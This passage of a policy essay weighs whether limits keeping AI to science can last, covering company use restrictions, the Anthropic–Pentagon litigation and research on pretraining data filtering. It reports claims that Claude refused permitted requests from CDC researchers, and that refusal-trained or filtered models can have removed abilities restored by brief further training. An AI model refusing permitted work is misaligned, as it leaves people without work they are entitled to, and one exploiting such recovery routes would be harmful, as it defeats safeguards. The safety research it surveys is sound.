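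These comparisons rest on very few cases, which were not chosen at random. CERN and TIA are famous because CERN's limit lasted and the TIA ban seemed to fail so quickly. Dozens of lesser-known statutes may have kept public laboratories to agriculture or meteorology. CERN also combines several features that might have helped its limit last, so its success cannot show which of them was necessary.

The dates also mark different kinds of change. North Rhine-Westphalia repealed its clause on a known day after a vote, so it is clear how long the clause lasted. ESA never repealed its clause, and one could date the end of the strict reading to the early 2000s, when the agency began to work on Galileo, or to November 2025. If only repeals count, ESA's clause has held for more than forty-five years. A reinterpretation is also harder to oppose than a repeal, since its supporters can say, as ESA does,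 that the rule always meant this.

The record on the third premise is mixed. The sponsors or their member governments could lift every one of these limits, and most did so, or tried to, after a change in threats or in government, though it often took them decades. If a domain restriction only had to last until researchers could reliably inspect what a model represents, thirty-nine years might be enough. TIA is the discouraging comparison. It is the only case here in which the forbidden use depended on predicting what people would do, and Congress wrote an exception into the ban.

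A government that wanted to copy CERN would also have to decide what a duty to publish means for AI. Publishing particle physics measurements does not change what CERN works on. But if a public laboratory published the weights, or parameters, of a powerful scientific model, anyone with enough computing power could continue training it on human text. Keeping the weights secret would make it much harder for outsiders to check that the laboratory had not done this itself.

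## Whether governments or companies keep limits better

A government that lifts its own limits might still be more reliable than a company. Google and OpenAI restricted military uses of their AI and later dropped the restrictions. Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, spent most of 2026 in court over two restrictions it refused to drop. The three companies' rules covered weapons and surveillance, and none had promised to confine its AI to science. These cases are therefore evidence of how companies keep promises about use, but little evidence of whether a company would keep models of people out of its systems.

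### Google and OpenAI

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine vision to pick out objects in drone footage. Several thousand employees signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew the contract. In June 2018 it published AI principles that listed four kinds of application it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates "internationally accepted norms". It said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and veterans' health care.

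Google deleted the whole list on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any particular use. The old list had lasted six years and eight months, a little longer than North Rhine-Westphalia's civil clause and a much shorter time than the limit on Japan's space programme.

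OpenAI changed its policies more quietly. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses as well as weapons development. The rewritten policies still prohibited using its services to develop or use weapons, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI presented the rewrite as a clarification, and journalists noticed the omission within days. The company then said that some national security work fitted its mission. In December 2024 it partnered with Anduril, an arms manufacturer, to improve defences against drones, and in June 2025 the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

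Google's change was redirection, because the company announced it and gave reasons. OpenAI's was closer to creep, because it deleted wording from a long document, which a reader could easily mistake for tidying. Nobody outside either company had a vote on the changes, and an outsider who had relied on the old wording had no obvious way to sue.

Both companies loosened their rules in ways that made it easier to sell to governments. This is evidence against relying on companies to keep limits, but it is also evidence of what governments ask companies for.

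### Anthropic's two restrictions

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed account of the Anthropic dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, under looser rules than Anthropic applies to the public. These rules allowed the department to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyber attacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a person making the decision.

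These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department asked Claude to do. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. So even this company's limits shrank under pressure from its customer before the dispute became public. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term.

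Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would designate the company a supply chain risk, shutting it out of defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin noted that the first threat treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

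Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, was still emailing Amodei about draft contract language and told him they were "very close".

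### Two laws and two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she found no evidence that Anthropic was one. But she considered the department free to buy its AI from someone else.

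A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. The second law covers risks from "any person", according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, so the judges did not need to find hostile intent. They also concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements.

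The majority relied on the government's evidence that Claude had refused requests from an agency's researchers and that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given less weight to what appear to be the same events. In her account, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. Amodei had also assured the department that the company did not object to its tools being part of the operation. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic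 Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (summarised in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, while Lin's injunction blocks the wider ban.

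### Whether a supplier can hold a limit

Anthropic has kept its two restrictions, but the Defense Department has still found AI without them. Hegseth told the company in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Amodei told his staff that its safeguards were "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor.

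The military did not immediately stop using Claude. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) repeats a CNBC report that Anthropic's models supported American operations in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. Anthropic could not have told from the prompts whether those operations respected its restrictions.

Anthropic claims that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It could apparently afford the loss, since its shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price when it listed in New York on 19 November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The Alan Turing Institute, by contrast, gave way within weeks of a minister's letter. A supplier with many private customers is much better placed to refuse a government than a research body that depends on grants. But private customers are also why companies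 want human models, so the source of a company's independence also makes it poorly suited to keeping AI limited to science.

### Whether it should

The government's main argument is about democracy. In a post quoted by Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but neither can replace Amodei. A future chief executive with different views might refuse to help with something most voters want.

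*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) objects on practical grounds that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. Michael recalled Anthropic's leaders telling him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander who depends on several suppliers, each with its own rules, could lose time making such calls during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

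The Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which its spokesman called illegal, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. If that is right, the restriction on surveillance doesn't forbid anything the department wants to do. It could still cause trouble if the two sides disagreed about what counts as mass surveillance, and a private company would then be interpreting the department's legal duties.

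Anthropic replied that the law may lag behind the technology. Amodei wrote to Michael that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that "existing law was not written to address". Suppose an agency may lawfully buy location records, read public posts and look up property deeds, and an analyst needs ten hours to combine these into a profile of one person. Profiling a million people would then take 5,000 analysts a year. No agency would do that, so legislators had little reason to forbid it. A model that writes a profile in a minute removes the obstacle while the law stays the same.

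The government's lawyers can also interpret the law in secret. From 2006 a court that meets in private approved the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. The public learned of the programme from a leak in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court held that the statute the government relied on had never authorised it. A contract for "all lawful uses" would presumably have allowed the agency to use a supplier's model on the records throughout those years.

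This is a strong argument for some check on the government, but that check does not have to be a company. Congress could write both of Anthropic's restrictions into law, which would bind every supplier and every agency. Until it does, a company's refusal is useful mainly because it is public. Legislators learned from the dispute what the department wanted to be free to do, and the lawsuit put the two sides' emails on record.

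Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is probably stronger than its objection to surveillance. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and a manufacturer normally knows more than its customers about how its product fails. Its objection to surveillance was partly technical, because Claude might collect more than its user intended, but it was mostly a political judgement. A company may reasonably refuse to sell on political grounds. Keeping a say in how the product is used after the sale is harder to defend, although the department had accepted that arrangement for two years and praised the results.

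### The two guardians compared

| | Government | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to widen use | Threats, new ministers, spare capacity | Revenue, competitors, large state customers |
| Who can lift the limit | A legislature, or an official if the limit is not in law | Executives, at any time |
| What outsiders can see | Laws, budgets and audits, but not classified work | Published policies, but few contracts and little of the actual use |
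| Who can object or sue | Voters, legislators, people the use harms | Staff, shareholders, parties to a contract |
| In an emergency | Can lift its own limits and override a company's | Can refuse, until the state compels it |

A government that has put its limit into law does better than a company on most of these points. The legal limits on public research lasted from five years to more than seventy, and lifting them usually took a vote or years of reinterpretation, while Google needed only a blog post to lift its own. But a government whose limit is only a policy has little advantage, because an official can change it as easily as an executive can change a company's.

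Governments do worse in emergencies, partly because they have a duty of defence that companies lack. After an attack, a minister would struggle to justify leaving a capable system unused because of a rule about its subject matter. Courts are also reluctant to intervene. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that when the Washington appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing military procurement "during an active military conflict".

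The comparison is lopsided because a state can override a company's limits, but not the other way round. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether the law could force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. If it could, a company's limits would last only as long as the government allowed.

Governments can also use secrecy to lift a limit unnoticed more easily than companies can. Part of Total Information Awareness continued under a classified exception, and the published budget of the national laboratories' sponsors includes unnamed agencies. Companies keep secrets too, but they can rarely have an employee imprisoned for revealing them.

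However, one part of a state can check another. Lin, a federal judge, ruled against the president. The administration obeyed her preliminary order in the spring and removed the labels it covered, according to PBS News' *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Retired military officers, former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on Anthropic's side. Nobody could have brought a similar case when Google deleted its list. But these checks work best when someone with money and lawyers has suffered a definite injury. A public laboratory that quietly trained its chemistry model on human text might injure nobody in a way that a court would recognise.

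### Public programmes that run on company models

Many public programmes now run on company models, as the Genesis Mission partly does, so limits on their use depend on both the government and the company. This arrangement makes a limit stronger only if both must agree to a new use, because the stricter partner's limit then applies. If either can go ahead alone, the programme is bound only by the looser limit.

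Anthropic's contract looked like the first arrangement but worked like the second. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California included undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not view the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in use. The department could therefore have broken either restriction without the company finding out. At the CDC, by contrast, the stricter limit prevailed for a while because the refusals came from the model. The drawback was that they held up public health researchers.

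A government can also change suppliers. Suppose five companies sell comparable models, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing a particular use. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the government would find a willing supplier about two times in three. In practice the limit is probably even less likely to hold, because Hegseth's rule about contract terms selects companies that agree in advance, and the others have seen what happened to Anthropic.

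Disputes between the partners can also disrupt work that neither objects to. Anthropic's dispute with the government was about domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but after Trump's order, the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's models, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access to Claude. A public science programme that depends on one company's model could lose access to it because of the company's dispute with another department.

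None of these contract terms would keep models of humans out of a programme, because a general language model contains them whatever its permitted uses. A supplier could help only by selling a model trained on scientific data alone, under a contract that barred the laboratory from training it further on human text. The laboratory could ignore that clause if it held the weights, as the Defense Department could have ignored Anthropic's. A supplier that kept the weights and ran the model itself could see a breach and cut off access.

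The September ruling makes that second arrangement harder to offer to the American military. According to Boston 25 News' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), Katsas thought the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed. The department would have much more reason to fear a supplier that could switch off a laboratory's model. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests that the government may now be able to use the law against any domestic supplier whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. The more effective a supplier's limit is, the more easily the government can exclude that supplier. Congress could solve this for a science programme by writing the supplier's right to refuse into the founding law, but a later Congress could repeal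 that provision.

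## Whether the limit can be built into the model

A law or contract forbids a use that the system could otherwise perform. If a system cannot predict people, it remains useless for that purpose even after a minister repeals the rule. This is a serious objection to the third premise, that sponsors lift their limits when priorities change, because a sponsor's intentions matter less when it gains nothing by lifting the limit. Researchers have tested a version of this idea by leaving dangerous subjects out of a model's training data.

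### What each kind of model lacks

A model trained only on physical data cannot process a question about a person. A protein language model, for example, is based on the design of ordinary language models, but its input is a string of letters that each stand for an amino acid. To detect benefit fraud with it, an agency would have to collect records about people, adapt the model to accept them and train it at length. Hardly anything the model had learned about proteins would help, so the agency would in effect be building a new one.

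A general language model instructed to avoid certain subjects still has knowledge of them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) explains that training a model to refuse leaves the ability in place, and determined users can recover it. The model's owner can do so even more easily, by deleting the instruction it wrote.

In the two intermediate designs, developers either filter a subject out of the text before training or confine it to a removable part of the model. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tested the second design on models of up to 5 billion parameters. During training, text on a sensitive subject such as virology always changes the part set aside for it and only sometimes changes the rest. With that part switched off, the model performs much like one trained without text on the subject.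 In a test with five versions, one training run replaced five and used a fifth of the compute. This design suits a developer with both trusted and untrusted customers, but it does little to restrain the developer, who can switch the part back on.

| Model | Why it is no use on people | What its owner would need to change that |
|---|---|---|
| Physical data only | It never learned language or behaviour | Data about people and roughly the training of a new model |
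| Subjects filtered out of the text | It lacks particular knowledge | Text on those subjects and some further training |
| Subjects in a removable part | The part is switched off | The switch |
| General model under instructions | It refuses | A new instruction or brief retraining |

### Deep Ignorance

The best-known test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by a team from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the British government's AI Security Institute. The team trained language models from scratch without text on hazardous biology. They wanted a safeguard for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

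They first used another language model to compile 6,178 technical terms typical of papers on such biology. Their strong filter discarded every document containing two or more of the terms, or 8.42 per cent of the 410 million documents in the main training set. A weaker filter passed those documents to a small classifier, which put the harmless ones back. Even the filtering that needed the most computing used less than 1 per cent as much as training did. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

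The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Many of the questions were easy to game, and always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 for random guessing. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the strongly filtered one 35. In a harder format, in which a model could not compare the answers with each other, the unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered one 24, no better than guessing. Filtering lowered the model's average on four general tests by only half a percentage point.

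O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times more than safeguards added after training could withstand. Further training on unrelated text did not restore the biological knowledge either, but it quickly disabled one of the leading safeguards added after training. A laboratory that adapts a general model to its own work could therefore remove such a safeguard by accident.

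The resistance is modest in absolute terms, because 305 million tokens is about one part in 1,800 of the original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100 of computer time. O'Brien and colleagues thought obtaining the text might be the bigger obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make.

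Filtering also failed when someone supplied the missing information. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a summary of the relevant paper. Similarly, a language model with no stored knowledge of a claimant could read her file, but a protein model could not.

### Newer results on filtering

Later experiments suggest that filtering works better as models grow. Rathi and Radford removed medical content token by token. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they discarded whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

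Maiwald and colleagues studied models much closer to science-only AI. They trained protein models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. In one task, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein, and the team scored how well the predicted ranking matched laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest models, scores on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for those trained with viral proteins and by only 0.071 for those trained without them. On other proteins, both groups improved by about 0.23.

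The filter's effect was very uneven. Among the virus families the team could measure well, one family accounted for about three-quarters of the largest model's loss in predicting viral sequences. An inspector who saw only the average would overestimate the filter's effect on the other families.

Further training on the withheld proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for less than $80 of computer time even with the largest model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so it might become an obstacle for much larger ones. The team still concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard.

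Viral proteins are similar to what the model already knew, so this result is weaker evidence against domain restriction than it looks. A model that has learned from millions of proteins needs little extra training to handle a few more kinds, but it has no comparable knowledge to build on when the new task is to predict which claimants are lying. A filter is therefore harder to undo the further the forbidden subject is from the permitted ones. Even when the subjects are unrelated, a programme can get around the filter by training another model from scratch, so the filter adds at most the cost of that training.

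### People are in nearly all text

The biology in *Deep Ignorance* is narrow and appears in a small share of documents. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for such precise facts but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Knowledge of human behaviour is much more like those tendencies than like the biology.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to filter out a broader theme, discussion of AI systems. Their filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the main training data. They then gave the models scenarios in which an AI assistant could behave well or badly. The unfiltered model chose the bad action 45 per cent of the time and the filtered model 31 per cent. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI, about 1 per cent of the training data, reduced the figure to 9 per cent.

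Filtering changed the model's expectations about AI assistants but did not remove its ability to form them. The model may have used what it had learned about people, though the experiment did not test that. A domain restriction would have to remove the relevant ability itself.

Models can also learn from stray fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some basic French from English documents that occasionally quoted a French phrase. A filter for human behaviour would have far more to remove, because human behaviour shapes technical and practical writing as well as novels and letters. A recipe writer anticipates what a cook will find confusing, and a chemist writing a paper tries to satisfy a sceptical reviewer.

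Removing all of that would leave only measurements, formulas and perhaps some computer code, so developers would end up with a model trained on physical data anyway. None of these experiments tried to filter out all text about people. A shortage of suitable text might slow down someone restoring a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, but text about human behaviour is about the easiest training data to find.

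A strict technical limit therefore deprives scientists of agents that read the literature and propose experiments, as URSA does at Los Alamos. They can still have a model of proteins, plasma or the weather that contains no information about people.

### The same machine could train a language model

The size of Isambard-AI, Britain's public AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, gives an idea of how long it would take to train a different model. *System Specifications*, from the university's supercomputing centre, BriCS, lists 168 chips in the first phase and 5,280 in the second, for a total of 5,448.

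Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to correct the model afterwards. A language model with 7 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of text therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²² operations.

If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, all 5,448 chips together would perform about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ a second and finish in about 19,300 seconds, or 5.4 hours. This estimate excludes preparing the data and tuning the model afterwards, both of which could take much longer.

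The assumed speed is realistic. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 chip-hours to train each of their models on the same type of processor. Scaled to the larger model and dataset, that comes to about 29,000 chip-hours, almost exactly the calculated figure. However, they used only 128 chips at a time, and coordinating thousands usually wastes some capacity. Isambard-AI's two phases are also separate systems, and the second alone would take about 5.5 hours, while the first alone would take about a week.

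At $4 per chip-hour, the price Maiwald and colleagues assume, the run would cost about $117,000. That is roughly 1,500 times as much as restoring their largest protein model, but a government could easily afford it. The resulting model would be far weaker than the best commercial models of 2026. It might still be good enough for a narrow official task, as the Alan Turing Institute's smaller health model was. An agency in a hurry could also download an open-weight model instead of training its own.

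Isambard-AI was meant for more than science from the start. Design slides from 2023 on the website of the research council STFC list training very large language models among its intended workloads. According to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*, access has since widened from universities and industry to start-ups. Maiwald and colleagues used the machine for their work on protein models, so a science programme and a language-model developer can use the same chips without modification.

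### Controls on data, computer time and publication

An organisation, its computing infrastructure and its models can all drift toward security and human-facing uses. A technical limit protects only the model, and works well only if the model was trained on physical data. The organisation and its infrastructure would need other controls.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the models, or to the data that would restore what a filter removed. Controlling data works better for some human-facing uses than for others. A data rule would not reliably prevent a laboratory from building a chatbot or a system for persuasion, because nobody can restrict access to the public internet. But particular agencies already hold tax files, health records and intercepted messages, and without these a model could not easily predict what a named person will do. Rules could bar a science programme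 from holding such records and require an independent custodian to approve each new dataset.

Controlling computer time is difficult. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* (2025) reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 chip-hours on the first phase between January and early June 2025. A run of 29,000 chip-hours would have stood out on that phase, but the full machine could finish it in one night. The number of hours also does not show what a job is about. By the same formula, the largest protein model needed about a seventh as much computing as the language model in the example, so a somewhat bigger protein model would look the same in the accounts. Restoring a filtered subject took at most 20 chip-hours, which hardly anyone would notice. Whoever schedules the machine would therefore need to know what data each job reads and check which finished models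 users install.

The laboratory should also publish lists of its training data, records of large computing jobs and the results of tests of what the model knows about people. It could keep the weights private and still let outside inspectors test the model on the laboratory's machines. The inspectors would need good tests, though, since the longest-answer trick shows how easily a score can be misleading.

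All of these controls are rules, so a sponsor could lift them too, and the third premise applies to them as it does to the original restriction. They are more effective when someone other than the sponsor operates them. A ministry that wants models of people would then have to ask one body for the data and another for the computer time, and either could refuse or make the request public. If the model were also trained only on physical data, a change of purpose would take several visible steps, whereas with a general language model the ministry might only have to change an instruction.
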